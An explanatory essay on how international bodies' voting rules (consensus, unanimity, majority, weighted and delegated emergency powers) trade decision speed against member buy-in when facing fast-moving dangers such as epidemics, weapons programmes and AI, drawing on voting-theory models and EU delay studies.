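# Decision rules for international bodies facing fast-moving catastrophic risks

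## What a decision rule does and why speed conflicts with consent

A decision rule is the part of an international organisation's constitution that specifies whose agreement, and how much of it, is needed to adopt a proposal. Some organisations decide by simple majority, some give a few large members most of the votes, and some cannot act if a single government objects. In ordinary business, the rule matters mainly because it affects who wins. It also affects how long a decision takes, which becomes important when a danger (an epidemic, a secret weapons programme, a run on a currency) gets worse during the weeks governments spend deliberating.

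Letting fewer states decide is the obvious way to speed up a decision, but the decision will have little effect if the states that have to carry it out refuse. An international body cannot compel its members. It has no police, its money comes from governments, and a state that loses a vote can ignore the result or leave.

Four bodies have long records under different rules. The 35-state Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acts on the findings of inspectors who check that governments are not secretly building nuclear weapons. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial distress and gives its larger economies more votes. Parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can tighten the phase-out schedule by vote. At the World Health Organization (WHO), one official, the Director-General,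 can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alert that the WHO issued over Ebola in 2026. Artificial intelligence raises the question of speed now because new capabilities arrive within months. The IAEA, a frequent model for an AI agency, dates from 1957 but took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

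### The rules

| Rule | What it takes to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member formally objects; there is no vote | Ordinary decisions of the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Unanimity | Every member votes in favour | The budget of ITER, the international fusion reactor project |
| Simple majority | More than half the votes | Most resolutions of the UN General Assembly |
| Supermajority | A required share above one half, such as two thirds or 85 percent | The IAEA Board's vote on its budget (two thirds) |
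| Weighted voting | Enough votes, where members hold different numbers of them | The IMF, where votes depend largely on the size of a member's economy |
| Double majority | A majority in each of two separately counted groups, or by two separate measures | The Council of the European Union: 55 percent of member states, with 65 percent of the population |
| Delegated emergency power | An official or small organ acts on authority that members granted in advance | The WHO Director-General's declaration of a PHEIC |
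| Reversed vote | Action goes ahead unless a stated majority votes to stop it | WTO trade rulings, which stand unless all members agree to reject them |

Under the WTO's definition of consensus, which Payton (2010) quotes in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, a proposal fails only if a member present at the meeting formally objects. A government that dislikes the proposal can therefore let it through by staying silent, which it cannot do under unanimity, where every member has to vote yes. Practice varies, and in the UN General Assembly an abstention may be enough to push a matter to a recorded vote. Payton cites a resolution on an IAEA report that went to a vote with 146 states in favour, none against and five abstaining.

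A blocking minority is the smallest group of members that can stop a proposal. In a board of 35 where everyone votes, twelve members can block a two-thirds decision, and under unanimity any one of them can. At the IMF, a change in voting shares needs 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, with more than 15 percent, is a blocking minority by itself. Emergency measures often carry an expiry date, after which they lapse unless members renew them. For example, a UN peacekeeping mission's mandate ends on a set day unless the Security Council votes to extend it.

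Real organisations mix these devices. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) lists five choices that designers face, and Forethought reproduces the list. Designers can give each state one vote or weight the votes, and they can set the bar anywhere from a bare majority to consensus. They can group states with similar interests into chambers that must each approve a resolution. Posner and Sykes call this cameralism, and a double majority counted by groups is a simple form of it. Designers can also limit the body's authority, by making its decisions non-binding or by keeping important matters out of its hands. Finally, they can apply different rules to different kinds of decision, so that a procedural motion passes more easily than a substantive one.

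Nothing on that list concerns time, which is a serious omission for a body facing a fast danger. Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its mostly Western partners set up in 1964, did include a time limit in its rule. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed unanimity or, failing that, the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. After 60 days the additional share fell to 8.5 percent for matters such as budgets, contracts and launches. Only the higher figure required some European support, so the Europeans could delay a launch for two months but could not by themselves stop it.

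The list is also limited to voting bodies, and a vote is only one way to act. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, distinguish between states pooling their authority, by giving up the national veto and accepting some kind of majority vote, and delegating it to an independent body such as a secretariat. They see no reason to expect the two to go together. An organisation may keep every member's veto and still have a strong secretariat, so states unwilling to be outvoted by each other might still let an official issue a warning.

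### From danger to remedy

The time between a danger and its remedy has five stages. Detection ends when someone notices the danger and reports it. Convening brings the members together with the matter on their agenda. The decision stage lasts until they adopt or reject a proposal. The entry-into-force stage lasts until the decision becomes binding, which for a treaty amendment usually requires national ratification. During compliance, governments and companies change what they do.

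A decision rule governs the decision stage and also affects the stages next to it. It may set how many members can call an urgent meeting, and it may make a decision binding on everyone without ratification. It does not help an inspector find a hidden laboratory. It does affect compliance, but indirectly, through states' willingness to obey.

At the decision stage, requiring consensus can halt action abruptly. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015) recounts how NATO was soon in dispute over who should control the campaign after France, Britain and the United States began bombing Libyan government forces in March 2011. France wanted political control to stay with the coalition, while Turkey wanted it inside NATO. Because NATO decides by consensus, Turkey was able to block the alliance's operational planning on its own. Delay was more gradual at the UN Conference on the Law of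 the Sea. Under a gentleman's agreement of 1974, delegates were not to vote on any matter of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Payton notes that they therefore had to decide everything twice, first by a two-thirds majority on whether those efforts had failed, and then on the text.

Speeding up the vote may help less than letting the decision bind sooner. Suppose that detection takes 30 days, convening 10, the decision 90, entry into force 180 and compliance 60, and that the danger doubles every 90 days. The remedy arrives after 370 days, when the danger is about 17 times its original size. If a majority vote cuts the decision stage to 5 days, the remedy arrives on day 285, when the danger is about 9 times its original size. If members instead keep the slow vote but let its result bind at once, the remedy arrives on day 190, when the danger is a little over 4 times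 its original size. These numbers are invented, and the comparison would reverse if ratification were quick and bargaining very long. But a reformer who looks only at the voting threshold may overlook a longer delay at another stage.

Referring a case from one body to another also adds a stage. The IAEA Board can find that a state has broken its commitments and report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot take forcible action itself. The Council must then make its own decision, which requires nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

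### Buy-in

Buy-in, meaning states' willingness to go along with a body, can be measured by whether they join, whether they comply with its decisions, and whether they stay.

Joining is the easiest to observe, though the number of members can mislead. If two or three states are the source of a danger, a treaty with 150 parties has failed if those states stay out. States in that position know how much their membership matters. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a producers' group, and Blake and Payton describe how the other founders conceded a unanimity rule to get it to join. At the Law of the Sea conference, the developing countries had enough votes to win on any question, but they accepted consensus because the industrialised states would not negotiate under majority rule and a seabed treaty without them would have been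 worth much less.

Compliance means the share of members that do what a decision requires by its deadline, including paying what they owe. Most theories of voting assume that the losers obey. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) instead treats each country as sovereign, so a voting system survives only if its members find it worthwhile to respect the results. In their model, unanimity is the best system over a wide range of conditions, which helps explain why such a slow rule is so common.

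To study whether states stay, one can count withdrawals and check whether the founders provided for them. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, find an exit clause in the charters of 39 of 94 organisations with unanimity (41 percent), 70 of 122 with majority voting (57 percent) and 37 of 48 with weighted voting (77 percent). They interpret the clause as insurance for states that expect to lose votes and want a lawful way out before they will join. They do not claim that the voting rule causes the exit clause, since founders settle both in the same negotiation.

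A study of withdrawals from 532 organisations since 1909 (corresponding author von Borzyskowski) found that withdrawals in general do not lead to an organisation's death, although losing founding members can hasten it. When economically powerful states left, the organisation seemed if anything more likely to survive, often because it reformed or the state came back. This is more reassuring for a lending bank than for a body meant to restrain the state that left, because a catastrophe may happen before that state returns.

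### Why the two pull apart

Posner and Sykes describe this conflict as a trade-off between two costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes, and exploitation costs are what a state suffers when others outvote it. Raising the required majority increases decision costs, because more states must agree, and reduces exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted. Blake and Payton make a similar point with four aims that states pursue when they design an organisation: control over outcomes, membership of important states, compliance, and responsiveness to events. They conclude that no voting rule achieves all four. Unanimity does well on the first three but badly on responsiveness, which a fast-moving danger requires.

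People repeat this claim more confidently than the evidence warrants. Blake and Payton argue for the effects of each rule from theory and cases, but their data cover only which rules founders chose. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) offers more direct evidence on output. It found that organisations whose members had pooled more authority produced more policy. Forethought also reports a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations, in which consensus rules were associated with lower ratings for problem-solving. But an organisation can make many decisions a year and still be slow in an emergency, and delegates' opinions of their own organisations don't measure speed.

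### From unanimity to majority and weighted votes

The earliest international organisations required unanimity, on the view that imposing a decision on a state against its will would violate its sovereignty. Technical unions began to use majority votes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because unanimity was impractical, their powers were narrow, and the experts who staffed them minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. After the First World War, the League of Nations kept unanimity for most purposes, while the International Labour Organization adopted majority rule and some commodity organisations weighted votes by members' imports and exports. The League's failure to settle the conflicts it existed to settle did much to discredit unanimity.

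In 1944 the founders of the IMF and the World Bank chose weighted voting. Most of the new United Nations system adopted majority rule, with a veto for five powers in the Security Council. In disputes over these arrangements ever since, rich states have demanded more power because they pay more, and poor states have appealed to the equality of sovereigns, a pattern O'Neill and Peleg (2000) describe in *Reconciling power and equality*. The World Inequality Database (2026) found that the countries with greater voting power contribute less relative to their income, which weakens the argument from payment.

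Decolonisation then began to erode the majorities that Western powers had held in bodies with one vote per state, and on Payton's account those powers pressed for consensus where they could be outvoted. By 2010 the General Assembly was adopting roughly three quarters of its resolutions without a vote. Payton also found 18 organisations whose charters provide for consensus first and a formal vote if it fails, half of them with weighted votes and half with equal ones. Major powers were among the founders of 78 percent of these organisations, compared with 59 percent of similar organisations without such a provision. The difference is consistent with Payton's account, but it is not statistically significant in so small a sample.

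The standard source for how often each rule is used is Blake and Payton's dataset, which covers 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought rounds the dataset's shares to 45 percent majority, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted. Daßler and colleagues, who dropped nine of the organisations and added seven newer ones, count 122 with majority voting (46 percent), 94 with unanimity (36 percent) and 48 with weighted voting (18 percent). Blake and Payton also report that few new organisations have adopted weighted voting since the late 1970s, and that unanimity has become more common relative to majority rule, other things equal.

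These shares reflect only the rule that each organisation's founding charter sets for ordinary business in its highest organ. A charter that provides only for consensus counts as unanimity, but the WTO counts as a majority organisation even though its members do not vote in practice. So the share of international decisions that can pass only if no member objects is probably well above 36 percent.

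The choice of rule varies widely with an organisation's size and subject. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation with five founders, none of them a major power, and no economic or security mandate has about an even chance of a unanimity rule. With fifteen founders the chance is about a quarter, and with more than forty it is close to zero, while the chance of majority rule is above 90 percent. Being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points. A focus on security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points, so governments have held on to the veto most firmly in the field where delay can do the most harm.

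## How the required majority changes speed and error

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of the conflict between making decisions quickly and protecting members from being outvoted. They wrote about citizens choosing a constitution, but their reasoning applies to any group that uses a decision rule and whose members have different interests.

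In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock ask which rule a member would want before knowing what questions will come up. The member weighs decision costs against exploitation costs, as in Posner and Sykes's trade-off, though Buchanan and Tullock call the latter "external costs". External costs are highest if any single member can commit the whole group, as in a town where any resident can order road repairs at the taxpayers' expense. They fall to zero under unanimity, but decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. The member's best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

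This argument gives no particular reason to choose a simple majority. The lowest total might be at 40 percent or at 80 percent, and it will differ between subjects. Where a decision could take away something valuable, such as property, a member will accept a lot of bargaining to keep a near-veto.

A second chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why the last few consents are so hard to get. Under unanimity, every member must consent, so each can hold out for the whole gain from the agreement. Under a looser rule, the others can seek someone else's consent instead. Buchanan and Tullock cite towns where a change to the zoning rules fails only if 20 percent of the neighbouring owners protest. A stubborn owner there will hesitate to refuse compensation, because too few neighbours may join the protest to block the change. Letting one person decide for everybody would take the least time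 and effort, but members will accept that only if they do not expect the decisions to hurt them much. By this reasoning, states should be more willing to let an official issue a warning than close their borders.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people choose rules in this way. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025), groups picked their own voting rule and tended to choose rules that required fewer votes when deciding was costly and external costs were low.

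The argument fits states less well than citizens, because it assumes that members cannot predict which side of future votes they will be on. A government with a secret weapons programme knows how it will fare in votes about inspections, so it will want unanimity however much that delays everyone else. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp and lasting divisions. They also conclude that divided communities face high costs of both kinds and should decide fewer things collectively, which for an international body would mean a narrow mandate.

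### How often a proposal passes

A simple formula shows how steep the climb to unanimity can be. Suppose that a body has n members, that each agrees to a proposal with probability q independently of the others, and that k of them must agree. The chance that the proposal passes is

P = Σ C(n, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j members agree.

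If each member of a 35-member body, the size of the IAEA Board, is 90 percent likely to support a proposal, it passes under unanimity with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs 24 votes and fails about once in 11,000 attempts. The table adds other thresholds and a more contested proposal that each member is 70 percent likely to support.

| Members who must agree, out of 35 | Chance of passing, q = 0.9 | Chance of passing, q = 0.7 |
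|---|---|---|
| 18 (simple majority) | almost 100% | 99.4% |
| 24 (two thirds) | 99.99% | 65% |
| 28 (four fifths) | 98% | 13% |
| 32 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 34 | 12% | 0.006% |
| 35 (unanimity) | 2.5% | 0.0004% |

For the popular proposal, most of the gain comes from the first few steps below unanimity. Allowing it to pass without the support of three members raises its chance of passing from 2.5 to 53 percent, and allowing it to pass without seven raises the chance to 98 percent. Lowering the threshold further, from four fifths to a simple majority, gains almost nothing and gives minorities less protection. For the contested proposal, the threshold matters across nearly its whole range. Individual vetoes also have a large effect. If five of the 35 members hold one, a proposal that each member has a 90 percent chance of supporting cannot pass more than 59 percent of the time, however low the general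 threshold.

The formula gives the chance of passing on one attempt, which is only loosely related to speed. If a failed proposal came back every month and members decided afresh each time, unanimity would take 40 meetings on average, or more than three years. In practice, this month's opponent will probably still object next month, so the delay depends on how long it takes to persuade or compensate that member.

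Members also do not decide independently. Suppose the 35 members form five blocs of seven, and each bloc votes together and agrees with probability 0.9. Unanimity now succeeds 59 percent of the time. A two-thirds rule, which requires four of the five blocs, succeeds 92 percent of the time. If all 35 always vote alike, every rule succeeds 90 percent of the time. Correlation therefore makes strict rules less likely to block action and lenient rules less reliable.

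Crises seem to increase this correlation. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026), an analysis of votes in the Council of the European Union from 2009 to 2025, found that consensus returned temporarily during Covid-19 and the first phase of the war in Ukraine, despite a general trend towards fewer unanimous decisions. A unanimity requirement may therefore be less of an obstacle once everyone can see the danger, but this helps little when a body has to stop a danger early, while the evidence is still ambiguous.

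### When to act on uncertain evidence

How strong should the evidence be before a body acts? Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed alarm, each measured against having made the right choice. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it is a mistake only if there is no danger. Holding back has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

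p > F / (F + M).

Suppose that sealing off a province costs $2 billion if the outbreak there would have died out anyway, and that failing to seal it off costs $18 billion if the outbreak spreads. Sealing it off then has the lower expected cost once the probability of spread exceeds 2/20, or 10 percent. A body that acted whenever the probability was exactly 10 percent would, on average, seal off nine provinces unnecessarily for every one that needed it, and still break even. Waiting until spread is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally costly.

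Members will not agree on F and M. The province's own government would suffer most from a false alarm and might put F at 8 and M at 2, which gives it a threshold of 80 percent. If all members see the same evidence and vote in their own interest, a body that needs k votes acts only when p exceeds the kth lowest threshold. Under unanimity, the state with the most to lose from a false alarm therefore sets the standard of proof for everyone. A two-thirds rule lets a body of 35 act without its eleven most reluctant members.

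The body can also wait before deciding. Suppose a real outbreak has done $1 billion of damage so far and the total doubles every 30 days until the body acts. A delay of d days adds (2^(d/30) − 1) billion dollars of damage, which is $1 billion after 30 days, $3 billion after 60 and $7 billion after 90. Multiplying this by p, the probability that the outbreak is real, gives the expected damage from the delay. For 90 days, that is $0.7 billion if p is 10 percent and $3.5 billion if p is 50 percent.

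Waiting may bring better evidence. If 90 days of testing would show for certain whether a closure is needed, the body avoids the risk of a needless one, an expected saving of (1 − p) × $2 billion. The saving is $1.8 billion at p = 10 percent, which justifies the wait, but $1 billion at 50 percent, which does not. The longest worthwhile wait is about 127 days at 10 percent and 48 days at 50 percent. These limits are proportional to the doubling time, so they fall to about 21 and 8 days for an outbreak that doubles every five days.

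A ninety-day delay to argue about who will pay for a closure does as much harm as a ninety-day delay for testing, but it teaches members nothing about the outbreak. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a fast danger makes decision costs rise more steeply as more members must consent, which shifts the best rule towards fewer consents. Emergency measures could cancel out this shift if they also do more harm to the members who lose the vote.

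### Whether unanimity prevents wrong decisions

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) presents a model in which requiring a unanimous jury can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, because jurors consider when their own vote will matter. This result challenges the usual defence of unanimity, which is that it reduces false alarms, like wrongful convictions, but allows more missed alarms, like wrongful acquittals.

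Their reasoning can apply to an international body, such as one whose 35 members must all agree before it acts. Suppose that danger and safety are equally likely beforehand, that a false alarm is as harmful as a missed danger, and that each member has private evidence that is right 80 percent of the time. If all members vote according to their evidence, the body almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses 99.96 percent of real dangers.

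When a body of 35 must be unanimous to act, a member whose evidence points to safety can change the outcome by voting no only if the other 34 have all voted to act. If those votes reflect their evidence, 34 pieces of evidence point to danger and one to safety, so voting yes looks wiser. But if everybody reasons this way, a yes vote no longer reveals much about the member's evidence. In the model's equilibrium, where no member gains by voting differently, members with reassuring evidence vote to act 93 percent of the time. The body then raises a false alarm in 15 percent of safe cases and misses 37 percent of real dangers. Under a simple majority, members can vote according to their evidence, and each error occurs about 3 times in 100,000. Enlarging the body does not help under unanimity. The false-alarm rate is 14 percent with 12 members, slightly lower than with 35, which is an instance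 of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result that wrongful convictions may increase with the size of the jury.

The model leaves out discussion before the vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) objects that real juries deliberate, and that a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. In the 1997 working paper, adding either limited communication or the possibility of a mistrial makes honest voting an equilibrium again under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

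The reply is convincing for juries. Members who can compare their evidence before voting don't have to guess what the others know from how they vote. But this works only if the members want roughly the same thing. A government that would bear most of the cost of a false alarm has a motive to play down its evidence, and one that hopes to damage a rival has a motive to exaggerate. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) reports that Feddersen later doubted that unanimity encourages discussion as well as people had assumed. The mistrial argument is weaker still for a fast-moving danger. A court can hold a new trial at modest cost, but a body that fails to agree and meets again a month later faces a larger danger.

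Jurors are also under pressure to reach a verdict. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, compares the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, with the jury in *12 Angry Men*. It points out that, unlike the jurors, the leaders are not locked in until they agree. Unanimity in the Council strongly favours inaction. Requiring unanimity among states is therefore more likely to lead to missed alarms than false ones, whatever effect strategic voting has on the rate of false alarms.

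All these jury models also assume that members' evidence is independent. If 30 of the 35 governments rely on the same satellite photographs, their 30 votes carry little more information than one. *When Consensus Acquits* considers the case where someone may have captured the judges. A unanimous verdict can then be less trustworthy than one with a few dissenters, because capture also produces unanimity. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rule was to acquit when every judge voted to convict.

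### Delay in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested Buchanan and Tullock's claim about delay on 48 Oxford students. Groups of three had to divide £20. In each round, every student proposed a division and all three voted on each proposal. The computer then picked one proposal at random, and only the vote on that proposal counted. If it failed, the money shrank by 10 percent and another round began. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity, in 15 paid periods with new partners each time.

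In the first round, 87 percent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent passed under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because a proposer needs two other people's consent under unanimity, but only one other person's under majority rule. Individuals also demanded more under unanimity. When offered about 30 percent of the money, the smallest share that theory predicts they would accept, 64 percent refused under unanimity and 48 percent refused under majority rule. Larger offers were accepted equally often under both rules.

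Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing a proposal is riskier under majority rule, because the next one may exclude the player who refused. In the last ten periods, more than three quarters of majority-rule proposals gave one player nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30 percent. The experiment therefore produced both problems in Buchanan and Tullock's argument, delay under unanimity and exploitation under majority rule.

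The delay cost little, however. A failed first round cost a group £2, so the expected loss was 60p under unanimity and 26p under majority rule. The difference in passing rates only just reaches statistical significance, in a test that treats the votes as independent even though the same few people voted repeatedly. A follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), found more delay in larger groups and under unanimity, but the gap between the two rules was no wider in larger groups. This is evidence against using the passing formula to predict behaviour, since the formula implies that delay increases much more under unanimity as a body grows.

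*Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes an experiment with conditions closer to an emergency. Every second that the players talked raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, which would leave them with smaller total payments than an agreement. Players still talked longer under unanimity. This suggests that a shared deadline does not by itself eliminate the delay.

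The characteristic mistake of majority rule is deciding too early. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* describes a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo (2002) that when the sum to be divided may grow with time, majorities tend to settle when waiting would have been better for the group as a whole. The equivalent in an emergency would be a majority that acts before useful evidence arrives because other states will suffer the consequences of a mistake.

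These experiments support the direction of the effect, and a veto probably makes governments bargain harder too. But the size of the effect does not carry over to governments, because the students knew there was something to divide and how much, and they had no parliament at home to satisfy.

### Delay in European law-making

The European Union allows a better test of how much the required majority matters, because the same governments pass some laws by unanimity and others by qualified majority, a supermajority of weighted votes. *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000) covers 5,183 proposals for binding legislation that the European Commission made between 1984 and 1994. It measures the time from each proposal to the Council's decision, using a method that can include proposals still pending. The median was 156 days, though one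 proposal on tax exemptions took 3,626. After adjusting for subject, type of law, year and the role of the European Parliament, the paper estimates that proposals requiring unanimity took 4.8 times as long as those under majority rules. Giving the Parliament a formal role almost quadrupled the time.

Majority voting had an advantage only in the early months. Once a proposal had been pending for 300 days, its chance of adoption in the next short period was about the same under either rule. Perhaps the easier proposals under majority voting had already passed by then, leaving only those that a vote could not help pass.

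*In the Shadow of the Vote* (Golub 1999) covers 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995, all of them for directives, which set goals that states must write into national law and are more often contentious. Between 1974 and 1979, directives under qualified majority took 74 percent less time than those under unanimity, a difference nearly as large as Schulz and König's. For proposals made from 1979 onwards, the saving fell to 13 percent, although the rules had not changed. Golub attributes the fall to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and fought the other governments over the budget. But his variable marks every proposal made in 1979 or later, so it would also pick up anything else that changed at the time, such as the second oil shock. Whatever the cause, the same rule gave very different results depending on how far governments disagreed.

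Reforms in 1987 put more than 80 percent of new directives under qualified majority, but decisions did not become faster overall. Golub attributes this to the same reforms giving the Parliament a larger role, which more than doubled the time a directive took. A reform that lowers the voting threshold but also requires another body's agreement may therefore save no time.

The possibility of a vote may matter more than actual voting. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, compare the vote to a nuclear deterrent, whose effect cannot be measured by how often anyone uses it. They trace an April 1975 proposal to suspend tariffs on various foods. Ireland alone opposed the cuts for several kinds of fish. A Commission official wrote that the prospect of a vote had helped bring about agreement. But the Council adopted the measure two months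 later under a different treaty article, which required unanimity, and Ireland kept higher tariffs on mackerel and herring.

It is hard to tell how much of the measured difference is due to the voting rule. Golub (2007) found serious methodological flaws in all four earlier studies using this kind of analysis, though a corrected model still showed qualified majority speeding up the most important types of legislation. Häge (2012) notes that the existing studies agree on this, but regards the causal effect of the voting rule as practically impossible to identify. The difficulty is that treaties assign the rules by subject. Governments kept unanimity for matters on which they expected to disagree, and those would have taken longer under any rule. The advantage may also have faded, since the voting rule no longer predicts how long the process takes for directives adopted after 2004.

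This evidence is only indirectly relevant to emergencies. More than two thirds of the proposals Schulz and König studied concerned agriculture and trade, much of it routine adjustment of existing law. Foreign policy, where the EU still relies mainly on unanimity, is a closer parallel. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (2023) concludes that the unanimity requirement has obstructed sanctions, action on human rights, and military and civilian missions. That conclusion rests on prominent cases of obstruction, which do not show how often unanimity caused no problems.

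Political attention can also shorten the process without a change in the rule. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Kopp and Reh, 2026) argues that EU laws move faster when national leaders name them as priorities at a summit. During the eurozone debt crisis, governments and the Parliament agreed on the first large package of new budget rules in 405 days, compared with an average of 639 for EU laws. A danger that doubles every 90 days would still grow more than twentyfold in that time.

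## Why outvoted states comply or leave

A government that loses a vote in an international body can carry out the decision, ignore it while remaining a member, or leave. The economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli modelled the choice between obeying and ignoring in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*.

### The outvoted state's calculation

In the model, the same states meet repeatedly, each time to consider a new proposal for joint action, such as going to war or adopting a common currency. Each state knows privately whether it would gain or lose. The states vote, and then each decides whether to take part. The action works only if they all do. If any state defects, cooperation ends and every state gets nothing from then on.

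An outvoted state therefore weighs one loss now against a series of gains later. Let L be its loss from complying once, G its average gain per meeting from keeping the body going, and d the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the next meeting relative to this one. The future gains are worth dG + d²G + d³G and so on, which adds up to G × d/(1 − d). The state complies if

L ≤ d/(1 − d) × G, which is the same as d ≥ L/(L + G).

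Suppose a state loses 5 by complying and gains 1 from each meeting of the body. It complies only if d is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. At d = 0.9, future meetings are worth 9 to it, so it complies, but at d = 0.8 they are worth only 4, so it defects.

The weight d depends on the government's patience, and it is lower if the government may soon fall or the body seldom meets. A government that values next year at 90 percent of this year has d = 0.9 in a body that decides something once a year. If the body decides something only every five years, d is 0.59, and the same government will accept a loss of no more than 1.4 times G. Maggi and Morelli conclude that busier organisations are more likely to adopt majority rule. By the same reasoning, a body that meets only in emergencies gives its members little reason to comply when outvoted, and they would have more reason if it also did routine work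 they value.

### When majority rule survives

Unanimity avoids the problem of defection, because no state has to act against its will, but it lets one opponent stop an action that would benefit the members on average. In the model, if d is high enough, the best rule is the majority threshold that members would choose if someone could enforce it. Otherwise, the best rule is unanimity. A high d requires patient governments and frequent decisions, which few organisations can count on, so unanimity is best over a wide range of conditions.

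In the model, a threshold in between is never the best choice. Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 percent does not reduce the loss to a state that is still in the minority, so it does not make that state more willing to comply. This qualifies the earlier calculation that letting three of 35 members dissent greatly improves a popular proposal's chance of passing. If the action needs all 35 members, it can still fail if one of those three defects.

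Maggi and Morelli also consider actions that can work without every state taking part. If enough states are willing, they can go ahead without the rest, as the countries that adopted the euro did without Britain. This version assumes that states which stay out get none of the benefit. But stopping an epidemic also protects states that did nothing to help, so even governments that favour action may leave the work to others.

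The model implies that even states with similar interests find unanimity difficult and need majority rule, as a small example shows. Suppose three states are each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, and that when the body acts, each supporter gains 1 and each opponent loses 1. If their views are independent, each state gains an average of 1/4 per meeting under majority rule and 1/8 under unanimity. An outvoted state loses 1, so it complies if d is at least 0.8.

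Now suppose that all three states have the same view on half the proposals. Majority rule is then worth 3/8 and unanimity 5/16, so the advantage of majority rule falls from 100 percent to 20 percent. States with similar interests therefore have less need for majority rule, but they can sustain it more easily because the body is worth more to each of them. An outvoted state now complies if d is at least 0.73.

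Paying outvoted states also helps. If the majority pays the outvoted state 2 towards its loss of 5, the required d falls from 0.83 to 0.75. But nobody can force the majority to pay, and a state that favours the action may vote against it to collect the money. If d is very low, unanimity is still the best the states can do.

The model is one way to explain why many organisations use different rules for different subjects. A state that defects loses everything it would have gained from the body in future, whatever the issue, but it is more tempted to defect when more is at stake. If L is 5 on sensitive matters and 1 on technical ones, and G is about 1, then for any d between 1/2 and 5/6 outvoted states will comply on technical matters but not on sensitive ones. The best arrangement is then majority rule for technical matters and unanimity for sensitive ones, much as the EU keeps unanimity for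 foreign and security policy.

### Catastrophic risks and the missing cost of delay

This last result is awkward for a body that deals with catastrophic risks. Closing borders and giving up a weapons programme are among the most sensitive decisions a state can make, so the model implies unanimity, the rule most likely to cause delay when it is most dangerous.

But the model has no penalty for delay. If the states reject a proposal, each gets zero, and the next meeting takes up an unrelated matter. The benefit of acting could include the harm that action prevents, but a rejected problem cannot come back in a worse state, and worsening with delay is what defines a fast-moving danger. The finding that unanimity is best over a wide range therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to such dangers.

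The outvoted state's calculation changes if the danger grows over time. Suppose a state would lose 8 by closing its border, and the joint closure would spare it damage worth 3. Its net loss is 5, so it complies if d is at least 5/6. If the members wait until the closure would spare it damage worth 7, its net loss is 1, so it complies if d is at least 1/2. Delay makes this state easier to bind only because the danger has grown.

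When a state is itself the source of the danger, most of the damage falls on others. For a government with a secret weapons programme, L may therefore stay high however urgent the matter becomes for its neighbours. In the model, "high-stakes" means that opponents lose a lot by complying, which is true of an order to disarm but may not be true of an epidemic that threatens everyone.

A catastrophe can also shorten the future on which compliance depends. If d would otherwise be 0.9, but cooperation has a 20 percent chance of collapsing before each meeting regardless of whether states comply, the effective weight is 0.72. The future is then worth about 2.6 times G instead of 9 times.

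The threat to stop cooperating forever is also hard to believe because, as Maggi and Morelli acknowledge, members would have a strong incentive to start cooperating again after a defection. They suggest expelling the defector instead, since the others would lose only a little. That is plausible for a trade club with many members, but expelling a state that is developing a dangerous technology would remove it from the body's supervision.

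### Unequal states and weighted votes

Maggi and Morelli treat all states as alike before each issue arises, but their closing remarks suggest what would change if some were more powerful. A state that can manage well without the body has less to lose from its collapse. If G is 0.5 for such a state and L is 5, it complies only if d is at least 0.91, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary member. Between those values, the body can get ordinary members to comply but not the powerful one, so the best rule may give the powerful one a veto.

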